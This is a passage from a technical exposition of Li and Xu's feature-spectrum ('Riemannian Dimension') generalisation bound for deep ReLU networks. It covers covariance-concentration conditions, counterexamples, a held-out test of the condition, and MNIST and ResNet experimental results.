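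The prior probability of the neighbourhood of W is at least the probability of drawing a good subspace times the probability of landing near W within such a subspace. Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum. If one subspace in a thousand is good and the probability of landing near W within a good one is 1/100, the pointwise dimension is at most ln 1,000 + ln 100, or about 11.5.

Lemma 2 states how closely the randomly drawn subspace must approximate the span of the r leading eigenvectors. Let P project onto that span and P̄ onto the drawn subspace. If the matrix G^½(P − P̄) multiplies no vector's length by more than √n·ε/(4R), then a uniform prior on the drawn subspace gives nearly the same dimension as before, with 40 replacing 8 in the formula for d_eff. The factor G^½ makes the requirement stricter along strong directions than along weak ones.

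In the two-neuron example at a resolution of 5, only the direction (1, 1) is active, so the subspace is a line in the plane. The condition becomes √17·sin θ ≤ 0.79, where θ is the angle between the drawn line and (1, 1). It holds for θ up to about 11 degrees. A random line is that close with probability 11/90, or about 12%, so the term for finding the subspace is ln(1/0.12), about 2.1.

Lemma 3 bounds this term in general. Earlier results on random subspaces used a distance that weights all directions equally. Applying them here would treat every active direction as if it were as strong as the strongest one. For the first spectrum in the table, the three logarithms ln(2λₖ) are 9.2, 6.9 and 4.6, which sum to 20.7. The cruder method would use three times 9.2, or 27.6. Li and Xu prove a version that keeps the individual eigenvalues, with a prior over subspaces that depends on neither the spectrum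 nor ε.

For a layer with dₗ neurons and dₗ₋₁ incoming features, the two complexity terms are of similar size. All dₗ neurons receive the same features, so their weight vectors can share one subspace, which the prior needs to sample only once per layer. This gives a term of about dₗ₋₁·d_eff. Each neuron then needs its own position inside the subspace, which adds about dₗ·d_eff in total. A matrix with dₗ rows, dₗ₋₁ columns and rank r has r(dₗ + dₗ₋₁ − r) free parameters. Up to logarithms, the trained layer's complexity is therefore no greater than that of a weight matrix of rank r_eff, even if its actual weights have full rank.

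Theorem 4 adds up the layers. Li and Xu define the Riemannian Dimension as

d_R(W, ε) = Σₗ [ (dₗ + dₗ₋₁)·d_eff(Aₗ) + ln dₗ₋₁ + ln n ], with Aₗ = L·Mₗ²·Fₗ₋₁Fₗ₋₁ᵀ,

and prove that some prior, chosen without the data, keeps the pointwise dimension of every network in the class below it. The term ln dₗ₋₁ pays for choosing the rank. The term ln n pays for one more stage, in which the prior chooses a scale for the weights from a list where each entry is twice the one before. Thanks to that stage, the radius in d_eff is proportional to the norm of the trained weights instead of the largest norm in the class. (If the trained norm is below R/2ⁿ, the radius uses R/2ⁿ.) "Riemannian" refers to a geometry in which the measure of distance varies from point to point, as the matrices Aₗ do with W.

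### The bound for deep networks

Theorem 4 measures the distance between networks on the training sample, but Theorem 2 uses the mixed distance, which includes the population. To combine them, Li and Xu replace each feature Gram matrix FFᵀ in the Riemannian Dimension with

FFᵀ + nΣ,

where nΣ is the population counterpart of FFᵀ. Call the result the mixed Riemannian Dimension. Theorem 5 then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all networks whose weights have norm at most R satisfy

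gap(W) ≤ C · ( β · min over α of { α + (1/√n) ∫ from α to 1/β of √(d_R(W, cε)) dε } + √( ln(2 ln(2n)/δ) / n ) ),

with d_R the mixed version, and c and C constants that do not depend on the problem.

The loss must change by at most β times the change in the network's output. The loss that counts wrong classifications does not meet this condition, because it jumps between 0 and 1. A common substitute falls gradually from 1 to 0 as the correct class's score rises above the others, and a bound on its population value also bounds the classification error. The features must have finite mean squares on the population, and the constants Mₗ must hold on both the population and the training sample.

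Li and Xu call the theorem unconditional because it does not assume subspace isomorphism. It holds even if some neuron responds only to rare inputs missing from the training sample, because the mixed matrix includes the term nΣ, which covers that neuron's direction.

Because of the same term nΣ, we cannot compute the bound from the training sample. The theorem shows that a network's generalisation gap is small if its features are compressed on the training sample and the population taken together.

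Replacing the mixed matrix with FFᵀ would make little difference if its two parts, nΣ and FFᵀ, were equal. The mixed matrix would then be 2FFᵀ, and doubling the spectrum adds only ½·ln 2, about 0.35, for each direction already counted, plus the contribution of any direction that newly crosses the threshold. The argument does not need exact equality. Li and Xu's Theorem 6 replaces the mixed matrix with FFᵀ, at the cost of worse constants, for samples on which subspace isomorphism holds.

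### Comparison with older bounds

The oldest competing bounds use the VC dimension, which for a network depends only on its architecture. A University of Washington (2025) lecture lists two problems with these bounds. They are far above 1 for networks with more parameters than examples, and they take the same value for a network that fits random labels as for one that fits true labels. The Riemannian Dimension depends on the trained weights, so it can differ between two such networks, though Theorem 5 does not guarantee that it will.

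The VC dimension of a ReLU network with P weights and L layers is of order P·L, times a logarithm. For ten layers of 512 by 512 weights, P·L is about 26 million. The corresponding count in the Riemannian Dimension, before logarithmic factors, is (dₗ + dₗ₋₁)·r_eff summed over layers. This would be 204,800 if every layer had an effective rank of 20, and 5.2 million, or 2P, with full effective rank. The large reduction therefore depends on the features being compressed. In Li and Xu's experiments, however, the Riemannian Dimension remained in the millions, well above the number of training examples.

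Norm-based bounds depend on the trained weights. They typically multiply the spectral norms of the layers, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it lengthens a vector. Li and Xu recover a bound of this type from Theorem 5 by using the inequality ln x ≤ x to replace a sum of logarithms of eigenvalues with a sum of the eigenvalues. For the first spectrum in the table, this increases the sum from 20.7 to 11,100. They then bound the sum of the eigenvalues by the squared size of the inputs times the squared spectral norms of the layers below.

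If ten layers each have spectral norm 2, the product of their norms is 1,024. This factor multiplies a norm-based bound, but it adds ln 1,024, about 6.9, to the effective dimension for each direction already counted.

Li and Xu illustrate what they call an exponential separation with a network that has a single weight, equal to 1, and no nonlinearity. Every input is the number eᵗ, for some t ≥ 1, and the sample size is n = e⁴ᵗ, rounded up. The mixed matrix is the single number 2n·e²ᵗ, and the Riemannian Dimension is of order t + ln(1/ε). Theorem 5 gives a bound of order √(t/n), or √t·e⁻²ᵗ. The norm-based bound is proportional to the size of the input divided by √n, so it is of order e⁻ᵗ. At t = 5, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the two bounds are about 0.0001 and 0.007.

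The difference between the two bounds is exponential in t, which is the logarithm of the input's size. In terms of the size itself, B, the bounds are √(ln B)/B² and 1/B, which differ by a factor of roughly B. Both go to zero as B grows, and, as Li and Xu note, the example compares bounds and not actual gaps. It also has no depth and only one feature, so it demonstrates the benefit of logarithms over sums but not the effect of compressed features. Compression can widen the difference further, since the product of spectral norms doesn't depend on how the features spread over directions.

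Bounds based on the neural tangent kernel replace the network with its first-order Taylor approximation around the initial weights, which turns training into a linear problem with fixed features. The approximation is accurate when training barely moves the weights, as happens in certain infinite-width limits, but it leaves out the change in features that training normally produces. Theorem 5 uses the features of the trained network, however far its weights have moved from their initial values, but requires valid constants Mₗ. In their experiments, Li and Xu substitute products of spectral norms at the trained weights for these constants, and they acknowledge that such products may not be large enough for the whole neighbourhood.

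*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also derives a bound from the features of one trained model. It bounds the population loss partly through the intrinsic dimension of the model's embeddings, its internal feature vectors. In their analysis, that dimension determines how quickly the distribution of embeddings in a sample approaches the population distribution. Li and Xu instead use the spectrum of the features to measure how many other networks behave like the trained one.

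## When the condition holds and when it fails

Li and Xu's condition, their Definition 3, bounds nΣ by κ times FFᵀ on the active subspace and by b times the finite resolution ϑ outside it, where κ and b are constants. The ghost version puts the feature Gram matrix of a ghost sample in place of nΣ. In a network with L layers, the resolution for one layer's features at scale ε is

ϑ = nε² / (2L·M²·R_W²),

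where M limits the amplification by the layers above, and R_W is the norm of the weights times an unspecified constant. Both bounds must hold, with the same κ and b, for every layer, every network whose weights have norm at most R, and every scale ε up to 1/β. Standard results often give both bounds for one network at one scale, but it is difficult to get them for all layers, networks and scales at once.

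### One network, fixed in advance

If somebody fixes W before drawing the data, FFᵀ/n is an unbiased estimate of Σ, and the question is how accurately a sample estimates a covariance matrix. (Strictly, Σ is a matrix of second moments, because ReLU features rarely average to zero.)

The answer depends on how the eigenvalues of Σ spread out. Write ‖Σ‖ for the largest one, and r for the sum of all of them divided by ‖Σ‖. Statisticians often call r the effective rank, but it is not the count of eigenvalues above the resolution, so "trace ratio" is a safer name here. For Gaussian vectors with mean zero, Koltchinskii and Lounici (2014), in *Concentration Inequalities and Moment Bounds for Sample Covariance Operators*, show that the expected error ‖FFᵀ/n − Σ‖ has the same order as

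‖Σ‖ · max( √(r/n), r/n ).

The number of neurons does not appear in the bound. For a layer of 512 neurons with a trace ratio r of 20 and 50,000 examples, the bound gives an error of about 2% of ‖Σ‖, ignoring constants. A cruder bound that uses 512 in place of r would give 10%.

The constants can be large, though. Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Dimension-free Bounds for Sums of Independent Matrices and Simple Tensors*, proves a version with explicit ones. With probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, and whenever n ≥ 4r + t,

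‖FFᵀ/n − Σ‖ ≤ 20K² · ‖Σ‖ · √( (4r + t)/n ).

Here the features must be sub-Gaussian with constant K, meaning that for every direction v the mean of exp((v·f)²/(K²·vᵀΣv)) is at most 2. Large values are then about as rare as for a Gaussian of similar size. The features need not have mean zero. Gaussian features have K² = 8/3, and t = 3 gives 95% confidence. With these values, the right-hand side in the example is 2.2‖Σ‖, which is useless, but it falls to 0.49‖Σ‖ with a million examples. Zhivotovskiy made little attempt to optimise the constants, and Koltchinskii and Lounici's result suggests that the real error is far smaller.

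An error of η‖Σ‖ is enough for the condition at coarse resolutions. For any v of length 1, vᵀ(nΣ)v is at most vᵀFFᵀv + ηn‖Σ‖. On the active subspace vᵀFFᵀv is at least ϑ, and outside it at most ϑ, so both inequalities hold with

κ = b = 1 + ηn‖Σ‖/ϑ.

If η is 0.02, this gives 1.4 at a resolution of 5% of n‖Σ‖ and 21 at a resolution of 0.1% of n‖Σ‖. The second value is higher because an error that is small relative to the strongest direction can be very large relative to a weak one.

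### Rare activations

Heavy-tailed features have little effect on the population version of the condition, because it requires only a lower bound on FFᵀ. Oliveira (2013), in *The lower tail of random quadratic forms*, proves that the probability of a shortfall decays like a Gaussian tail under a fourth-moment assumption alone. Zhivotovskiy proves a similar one-sided result, with the error bound above, if the mean of (v·f)⁴ is at most K⁴(vᵀΣv)² for every v.

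Even this assumption excludes the earlier neuron that has activation M with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. Its mean square is M²/n and its mean fourth power is M⁴/n, so the smallest possible K⁴ is n and K² is at least √n. This cancels the √n in the denominator of Zhivotovskiy's bound, so the bound never falls below 20‖Σ‖·√(4r + t). A better proof would not remove this failure, because the neuron is 0 on every input in about 37% of samples of size n.

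A small-ball assumption rules out this behaviour directly. It requires two positive constants u and p such that, for every direction v,

|v·f| ≥ u·√(vᵀΣv) with probability at least p.

About pn of the n examples then contribute at least u²·vᵀΣv each, so vᵀFFᵀv is at least about u²p·vᵀ(nΣ)v, and κ is about 1/(u²p). For Gaussian features and u² = 1/2, p is 0.48 and κ is about 4.2. Two-sided estimates give better constants, near 1, but any fixed κ is enough. For the rare neuron, p is at most 1/n for any u. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) also suggests that assumptions of this type are hard to avoid. Its upper bounds on the error of linear regression rely on the lower tail of the sample covariance matrix, and it shows that a small-ball condition is necessary for such bounds.

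### After training

The features of a network trained on S depend on S, so S is not fresh data for them. Suppose that 1,000 candidate neurons each fire independently on a random 5% of inputs, and that n = 100. A given neuron stays silent on the whole sample with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the sample is nearly always informative about a neuron picked in advance. But about six of the 1,000 will be silent, and a training procedure that selected one of those would leave a zero in FFᵀ where nΣ has a substantial entry.

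Goeßmann and Kutyniok (2020) raise the same problem in *The Restricted Isometry of ReLU Networks*. They observe that less data would be enough for any single network where an optimiser might stop, but that where it stops is not independent of how well the sample represents that network. They therefore prove the estimate for all networks at once, as in uniform convergence.

The condition takes more examples to satisfy when it must hold for all features in a class at once than when it must hold only for given features. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (2020) separates the two requirements. Its "point-wise" assumption is that the sample covariance of given features lies within 10% of the population covariance in every direction. Its "uniform" assumption is that this holds simultaneously for all features in a class. For linear features that compress d input numbers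 into k, with sub-Gaussian inputs, the point-wise version takes about k examples and the uniform version about d, up to logarithms. With 3,072 inputs and 10 features, the requirement grows from tens of examples to thousands. If B is the d-by-k matrix that produces the features Bᵀx, then v·(Bᵀx) equals (Bv)·x, and as B varies, Bv can point in any direction of the input space, so the uniform version has to hold across all d dimensions.

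### The relative covariance estimate

Li and Xu reduce their condition to a single estimate. Let γ be below 1/4, and let ω be at most c₀ϑ/n for a small constant c₀. The estimate requires, for every v and every W in the class,

| vᵀ(FFᵀ/n − Σ)v | ≤ γ·vᵀΣv + ω‖v‖².

The first term allows an error proportional to the strength of the direction itself, and the second allows an error well below the resolution. Rearranging gives

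(1 − γ)·vᵀΣv ≤ vᵀ(FFᵀ/n)v + ω‖v‖².

On the active subspace, vᵀ(FFᵀ/n)v is at least (ϑ/n)‖v‖², so ω‖v‖² is at most c₀ times it. Outside the active subspace, vᵀ(FFᵀ/n)v is at most (ϑ/n)‖v‖², so the whole right-hand side is at most (1 + c₀)(ϑ/n)‖v‖². Multiplying by n gives both parts of the condition, with

κ = b = (1 + c₀)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.2 and c₀ = 0.01, this is about 1.26. In the two-neuron example, the training eigenvalues were 17 and 1. With a resolution of 5, nΣ could be as large as about 21.5 along (1, 1) and 6.3 along (1, −1).

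The ghost version compares two samples, so it needs the estimate for both. The ghost matrix can exceed nΣ, and FFᵀ can fall short of it. Writing ρ for (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), the two errors combine to

κ = b = ρ + (1 + ρ)c₀,

which is about 1.53 for the same γ and c₀. Only this version uses both sides of the estimate.

For a fixed network, the relative estimate follows from Zhivotovskiy's theorem after a change of coordinates. Replacing f by (Σ + ω′I)^(−1/2) f rescales every direction much stronger than ω′ to a size of about 1 and leaves the much weaker ones small. If Σ has eigenvalues λₖ, the sum of the eigenvalues in the new coordinates is

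D = Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + ω′),

a smooth count of the directions above ω′. The theorem then bounds the error by a multiple of √(D/n) times (vᵀΣv + ω′‖v‖²). If that multiple of √(D/n) is at most γ, the estimate holds with ω = γω′.

As an example, suppose nΣ has eigenvalues 5,000, 500, 50, 0.5 and 0.005, and the resolution is 2. If γ = 0.2 and c₀ = 0.01, then nω′ must be 0.1, and D is about 3.9. The sample size must be at least of order D/γ², or about 100, ignoring constant factors. Setting ω′ = 0 would equalise the directions completely and remove the additive error, but it would replace D with the full dimension.

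### The open question for two-layer networks

Li and Xu do not prove that the relative estimate holds for all networks at once. They ask whether sub-Gaussian or small-ball assumptions on the features within subspaces imply it, and propose starting with two-layer networks. A proof would have to control the squares (v·f(W, x))² for every unit vector v and every W in the ball. Li and Xu point out that the choice of v adds complexity of only about d, the number of neurons, rather than d², the number of entries in the matrix. The remaining complexity comes from varying W.

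No answer appears to have been published as of early December 2026, though there are related proofs. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) uses the small-ball method to bound the smallest singular value of a random matrix in a proof about neural networks. It derives the small-ball property by comparing second and fourth moments, but its random vectors are independent, whereas trained features share weights that depend on all the examples. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proves uniform convergence over the data for networks with one hidden layer. Neither result gives the relative estimate for learned features.

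An older theorem by Goeßmann and Kutyniok establishes part of the condition. A combination v·f(W, x) of first-layer features is the output of a shallow ReLU network with output weights v. For standard Gaussian inputs, they prove that the mean squared output on the sample is within a factor 1 ± s of its population value, simultaneously for all such networks whose population value is at least 1. For small s, the number of examples they require grows in proportion to the product of the fifth power of the number of neurons, the input dimension and the fourth power of the weight limit.

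Rescaling extends the theorem to weaker directions. If vᵀΣv is at least ω, dividing the output by √ω makes its mean square at least 1. The weight limit grows by the same factor of 1/√ω, so the required sample size grows by a factor of 1/ω². The additive term already covers directions with vᵀΣv below ω. For Gaussian inputs and one hidden layer, the half of the relative estimate that the population condition uses therefore holds for all W, with ω of order 1/√n.

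That ω is too large for a good generalisation bound. The estimate requires ω ≤ c₀ϑ/n, and ϑ/n is proportional to ε², so the smallest usable ε is of order n^(−1/4). For n = 10,000 this is 0.1 before constants, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. Reaching scales of order 1/√n would require an ω of order 1/n, and other input distributions and deeper layers would still need analysis.

### Scales near zero

Definition 3 includes every positive ε, so we can let ε go to 0 with the network and sample fixed. The resolution ϑ then goes to 0 too, at least for the last feature layer, where no layer above can alter the factor between ϑ and ε². Every direction in which the training features have any component eventually becomes active. The condition allows the population features at most bϑ outside the span of the training features, and this bound also goes to 0. The condition can therefore hold at all scales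 only if the population features lie in that span with probability one.

The condition usually cannot hold when the input dimension d₀ exceeds the number of examples n, because it includes layer 0, whose features are the inputs. The inputs in S then span at most n dimensions, so some unit vector v is perpendicular to all of them. If Σ has full rank with smallest eigenvalue λ, then vᵀ(nΣ)v is at least nλ, and a given b fails once ϑ is below nλ/b.

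As an example, suppose a one-layer network of norm 1 receives 1,000 standard Gaussian inputs of dimension 3,072, and the unspecified constant in the resolution ϑ is 1. Then nΣ is 1,000 in every direction and ϑ is 1,000·ε²/2. At ε = 0.1, ϑ is 5, so b must be at least 200. The layers that Li and Xu list for their CIFAR-10 networks avoid this particular obstacle because they have at most 16,384 features for 50,000 training images.

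Having more examples than dimensions does not save the condition, because W ranges over a whole ball. Consider inputs (x₁, x₂) in the plane and a three-layer ReLU network with two first-layer neurons,

A = ReLU(x₂),  B = ReLU(x₂ − τx₁/2),

for a small positive τ. Let one second-layer neuron compute z = ReLU(A − 2B). For positive x₁, A − 2B equals x₂ while x₂ lies between 0 and τx₁/2. From there it falls as τx₁ − x₂, reaches zero at x₂ = τx₁ and is negative beyond. If x₂ is zero or negative, A is zero, so z is zero. If x₁ is zero or negative and x₂ is positive, B is at least A, so z is again zero. The neuron fires exactly on the thin wedge where 0 < x₂ < τx₁.

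The n training inputs have n angles around the origin, so at least one pair of neighbouring angles is 2π/n or more apart. If τ is small enough, rotating the first-layer weights moves the wedge into that gap. Then z is zero on every training input, so its axis is an eigenvector of FFᵀ with eigenvalue 0 and is inactive at every scale. But z has a positive mean square under any distribution that gives every wedge a positive probability, so the condition fails for small ε. Scaling the weights down fits the network into a ball of any radius R without changing the inputs on which z is nonzero.

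This happens for every sample. The event that Theorem 6 assumes therefore has probability zero here, and the theorem, though correct, guarantees nothing.

The small-ball assumption can fail even with one hidden layer if v combines several neurons. Suppose three neurons have weight vectors w, w′ and w + w′, and v adds the first two activations and subtracts the third. The result is zero when w·x and w′·x have the same sign, and the smaller of |w·x| and |w′·x| when they have opposite signs. If w and w′ point in nearly the same direction, this combination is nonzero only on a thin pair of opposite wedges. The probability p in the assumption can therefore be arbitrarily small, so no fixed u and p work for every W in the ball. A positive answer to Li and Xu's question must either restrict the networks to which the assumption applies or handle such weak directions through ω.

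### Ignoring the finest scales

The integral in the generalisation bound starts at the cutoff α, so the proof needs the two inequalities only at scales above a constant times α. One could limit Definition 3 to ε ≥ ε₀, but the bound would then never be smaller than a multiple of βε₀. If ε₀ is about 1/√n, this weakens the bound only slightly.

In the Gaussian case with 1,000 inputs of dimension 3,072, this repair does not help. At ε = 1/√1,000 the resolution is 0.5, and b would have to be 2,000. The repair works if the inputs have little variance in the directions that the sample misses.

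For the wedge, the result depends on the size of the weights. With standard Gaussian inputs and small τ, z is about the input's distance from the origin times the smaller of its angles to the wedge's two edges, so the mean of z² is about τ³/(12π). For n = 10,000, the largest gap between neighbouring angles is typically about (2π/n)·ln n, or 0.0058. Setting τ to this gap gives the population matrix nΣ an entry of about 0.00005 for z. The weights above, with an extra weight of 1 in the last layer, have a norm of √8, or about 2.8. If b and the unspecified constant are again set to 1, the condition fails only below ε = 0.0005, which is far smaller than 1/√n = 0.01.

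Multiplying all weights by s, however, multiplies z by s² and its mean square by s⁴. It also lowers the resolution by a factor of s², since ϑ is inversely proportional to the squared norm. The scale at which the condition starts to fail therefore grows like s³:

| Norm of W | Condition fails below ε = |
|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.0005 |
| 7.7 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.72 |

A single 512-by-512 weight matrix has a norm of about 32 at a common random initialisation, with variance 2/512 per weight. For a ball that large, a cut-off that excludes the wedge would make the bound on the gap almost trivial. A larger b lowers these scales only in proportion to 1/√b and worsens the constants in the bound.

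A better fix is to stop requiring the condition to hold for every W. In Li and Xu's proof of Theorem 6, the argument for a given W compares nΣ and FFᵀ only for the features of that W, and the proof relies on Theorem 2, which holds for all predictors simultaneously. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every network that satisfies the two inequalities at the scales the integral uses. Wedge networks in the ball matter only if training produces one. One must still show that the trained network satisfies the inequalities, which requires either a theory of which networks training produces or data outside the training sample.

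### Sample splitting

Li and Xu mention sample splitting and cross-validation as another possible route. Suppose we train the network on a set S₁ of n₁ examples and hold out a set S₂ of n₂ others. The trained network does not depend on S₂, so the covariance results for a fixed network apply to its features on S₂, without the need for a bound that holds for all W at once.

The held-back features can then be used to bound the unknown term n₁Σ in Theorem 5, whose bound uses F₁F₁ᵀ + n₁Σ. If F₁ and F₂ contain the features on S₁ and S₂, the relative estimate bounds n₁Σ by a constant times (n₁/n₂)·F₂F₂ᵀ plus a term below the resolution. This doesn't require F₁F₁ᵀ to resemble n₁Σ, so a neuron that is silent on S₁ but fires on S₂ only adds to the complexity. The method still needs an assumption that rules out activations too rare to appear in S₂, and limits on later layers' amplification that hold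 for the population.

If S₂ has labels, however, it is much easier to bound the population loss by computing the average loss on S₂. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, as it does to any network fixed in advance, with no assumption about features. A bound through the feature spectrum could still help explain why the gap is small, but it would be a poor guarantee by comparison. The case for splitting is stronger when labels are scarce, because feature matrices can be computed without them. A large set of unlabelled inputs could serve as S₂, leaving all labelled examples for training.

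Reusing S₂ weakens the argument. Someone who trains 1,000 networks and chooses one by its results on S₂ needs the covariance estimate to hold for all 1,000, which adds ln 1,000, about 6.9, to t in Zhivotovskiy's bound. That increase is tolerable, but adjusting the weights continuously in response to S₂ would bring back the original problem. Cross-validation trains a separate network for each held-back part, but a final network trained on all the data has no fresh examples left.

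A proof that uses splitting may still need a uniform assumption elsewhere. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* learns features from several source tasks, then fits a linear predictor to them on fresh data from a new task. The features are fixed by then, so the fresh data need only satisfy the point-wise assumption. The theorem still assumes uniform concentration for the source data, from which the features are learned.

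## Testing the condition from feature Gram matrices

The trained weights and training inputs determine every layer's observed spectrum and active subspace, but they don't show how much of nΣ lies in directions that the training features hardly occupy. Splitting S in two after training doesn't help, because a neuron that is inactive on all of S is inactive on both halves.

*Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* (2026) finds a consistent result in simpler models, which have random features and learn only their output weights. It expands the training error and the generalisation gap in terms of fluctuations of the kernel matrix. The correction to the training error depends only on fluctuations among the training inputs, while the correction to the gap also depends on fluctuations involving other inputs.

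*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares the rank of a two-layer ReLU network's tangent features (the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight) on the training inputs with their rank on the training and test inputs together. When all the biases lay inside the training domain, the two ranks were equal and the test loss fell steadily. When one bias lay outside the domain, the combined rank stayed above the training rank and the test loss stayed high. The unobserved direction hurts generalisation because gradient-based training cannot correct a direction that no training input excites. Rank counts even very weak nonzero directions, whereas Li and Xu's condition excludes those below the resolution.

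### A test with held-out inputs

Suppose we train a network on S and hold out a second sample S′ of the same size n, which we don't use to choose anything about the network. The following procedure then measures κ and b, the two constants in the ghost version of the condition, at the trained weights.

1. Run S and S′ through the network in the same way, without random augmentation. For each layer, compute B = FFᵀ from the features on S and A = F′F′ᵀ from those on S′.
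2. Choose a scale ε and compute the resolution ϑ = nε²/(2L·M²·R_W²). Here M limits the amplification by the layers above these features, and R_W is proportional to the norm of the weights.
3. Find the eigenvectors of B with eigenvalues of at least ϑ. Put them in the columns of a matrix V and their eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix Λ. The projectors are P = VVᵀ and Q = I − P.
4. Compute κ̂, the largest eigenvalue of Λ^(−1/2) VᵀAV Λ^(−1/2).
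5. Compute b̂, the largest eigenvalue of QAQ divided by ϑ. This is the leakage outside the active subspace.
6. Repeat over layers and scales, and record the largest κ̂ and b̂.

Step 4 solves a generalised eigenvalue problem, VᵀAVw = κΛw. The largest κ is the largest ratio of vᵀAv to vᵀBv over the active subspace. Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Fisher-IRG*, solve a similar problem to find directions in which a model's predictions respond more to changes of meaning than to changes of wording. Their estimated matrices can lack full rank, so they add a small multiple of the identity to the matrix in the denominator. The test here doesn't need this term, because every eigenvalue in Λ is at least ϑ. Their method of avoiding large matrices also works here. For a layer with 16,384 features, one can compute Av as F′(F′ᵀv) without storing A.

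In the earlier two-neuron example, B has eigenvalues 17 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1), and the ghost matrix A has 6 and 4. The test gives:

| Resolution ϑ | Active directions | κ̂ | b̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 1) | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.35 | 2 |
| 1 | both | 4 | 0 |

The excess along (1, −1) counts as leakage while that direction is inactive and raises κ̂ once it becomes active, so a test that checks only leakage or only κ̂ could miss it.

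We only need to check one ε per eigenvalue of B, because between two neighbouring eigenvalues the projectors stay the same and b̂ is worst at the lower end. We can also vary ϑ directly, and then we need M only to convert ϑ back into ε.

Sampling noise alone pushes κ̂ above 1. For Gaussian features with mean zero and r active directions, a standard result from random matrix theory puts κ̂ near

( (1 + √(2y − y²)) / (1 − y) )², with y = r/n,

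when r and n are large and neither sample influenced the weights. With 30,000 examples in each sample, this is about 1.08 for 20 directions and 2.1 for 2,048. Real features are not Gaussian, so a third sample S″ makes a better baseline. Repeating the test with S′ in place of S and S″ in place of S′ compares two samples that are both new to the network. Any clear excess of the original κ̂ and b̂ over this baseline comes from training on S.

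If the held-out sample has only n′ examples, multiplying A by n/n′ corrects its scale, but the result is noisier. The test still cannot account for inputs too rare to appear in either sample.

A large b̂ is not always harmful, because the formula for ϑ uses one amplification factor for all directions. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) points out a similar problem with the usual measure of within-class variance, which penalises a network for variance in directions that the classifier does not use. Multiplying QF′ by the next layer's weights would show how much of the leakage passes through them.

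### A control with random labels

A useful control is to run the same test on a network of the same architecture trained on the same inputs with random labels, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. If κ̂ and b̂ are much larger for the random-label network, its training features misrepresent the population, and the condition distinguishes the two networks. If the values are similar but the Riemannian Dimension is much larger with random labels, the networks differ instead in the complexity of their features on S.

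The two networks might also have the same values for all three numbers, in which case neither the condition nor the dimension would explain their different gaps. This would not contradict Li and Xu's theorem if the bound were above 1 for both networks, since such a bound allows any gap.

The test checks the inequalities at only one W, while Li and Xu's definition requires them throughout a ball. This is enough for the trained network's bound, which needs them only at the network's own weights. As with sample splitting, labels for S′ would directly give a better guarantee, so the test is more useful for explanation than for certification. It can locate the layers and scales at which the training spectrum stops representing the population.

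### Li and Xu's experiments

Li and Xu computed the Riemannian Dimension from training features but did not measure κ or b, so their experiments show only how large the bound would be if the condition held.

The MNIST networks had nine hidden layers. The first two were always 2,048 neurons wide, and the other seven shared a width between 64 and 4,096. Training ran for 200 epochs of stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay. The six ResNets, with 20 to 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10 for 250 epochs with random flips and crops. For the analysis, Li and Xu treated the ResNets as fully connected networks by flattening each layer's activations into one vector.

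The ε that minimised the one-shot bound was found by numerical search, using products of the later layers' spectral norms in place of the amplification limits M. The table's last column gives the bound's complexity term without constants, √(d_R/n), where d_R is the Riemannian Dimension and n is 60,000 for MNIST and 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Gap (percentage points) | Riemannian Dimension (millions) | √(d_R/n) |
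|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, width 64 | 2.05 | 64.3 | 32.7 |
| MNIST, width 128 | 1.87 | 61.0 | 31.9 |
| MNIST, width 256 | 1.91 | 55.9 | 30.5 |
| MNIST, width 512 | 1.86 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| MNIST, width 1,024 | 2.15 | 52.7 | 29.6 |
| MNIST, width 2,048 | 1.60 | 49.7 | 28.8 |
| MNIST, width 4,096 | 2.10 | 48.0 | 28.3 |
| ResNet-20 | 7.52 | 8.8 | 13.3 |
| ResNet-32 | 6.95 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-44 | 6.27 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
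| ResNet-56 | 6.37 | 5.2 | 10.2 |
| ResNet-74 | 6.15 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| ResNet-110 | 5.76 | 2.6 | 7.2 |

The loss never exceeds 1, so a bound of 28 or 7 guarantees nothing, even before adding ε and the constants. For the widest MNIST network, the dimension would have to fall by a factor of 800 just to bring √(d_R/n) down to 1.

The bound improves on its competitors. Li and Xu put the Riemannian Dimension at about a thousandth of the VC dimension, which is right for ResNet-110, but it is about a fourteenth for the narrowest MNIST network. A norm-based bound they computed for the MNIST networks was above 10¹⁵.

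#### Does the dimension track the gap?

The bound, which is far too large, also fails to rank networks correctly on MNIST. The dimension falls at every step from width 64 to width 4,096, while the gap moves up and down, and the rank correlation between the two is about −0.07. Some of this may be noise, since an error rate of 2% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, but that much noise would also leave the experiment with little power to confirm the theory.

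The results look better for the ResNets, where the rank correlation between the dimension and the gap is 0.89. The dimension still rises from ResNet-20 to ResNet-32 while the gap falls. Depth alone ranks the gaps slightly better, with a correlation of −0.94, so we cannot tell from these six networks whether the dimension adds any information beyond depth.

#### Effective ranks on MNIST

Li and Xu attribute the falling dimension to feature compression. The later MNIST layers are strongly compressed. In the widest network, the last seven hidden layers have 4,096 neurons each but effective ranks between 12 and 59. They also found that effective ranks drop sharply after a short initial phase of training.

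However, these layers hardly affect the total. Multiplying each effective rank by dₗ + dₗ₋₁ and adding up the layers gives about 14.8 million for the narrowest network and 17.7 million for the widest. The first three weight matrices contribute 99.9% of the first sum and 94% of the second. Their incoming features are the images, with effective ranks just above 700, and the two layers of 2,048 neurons. The first of these two layers keeps almost full rank at every width. The effective rank of the second layer falls from 2,048 to 1,009, but its contribution still grows because it feeds a much wider layer in the largest network.

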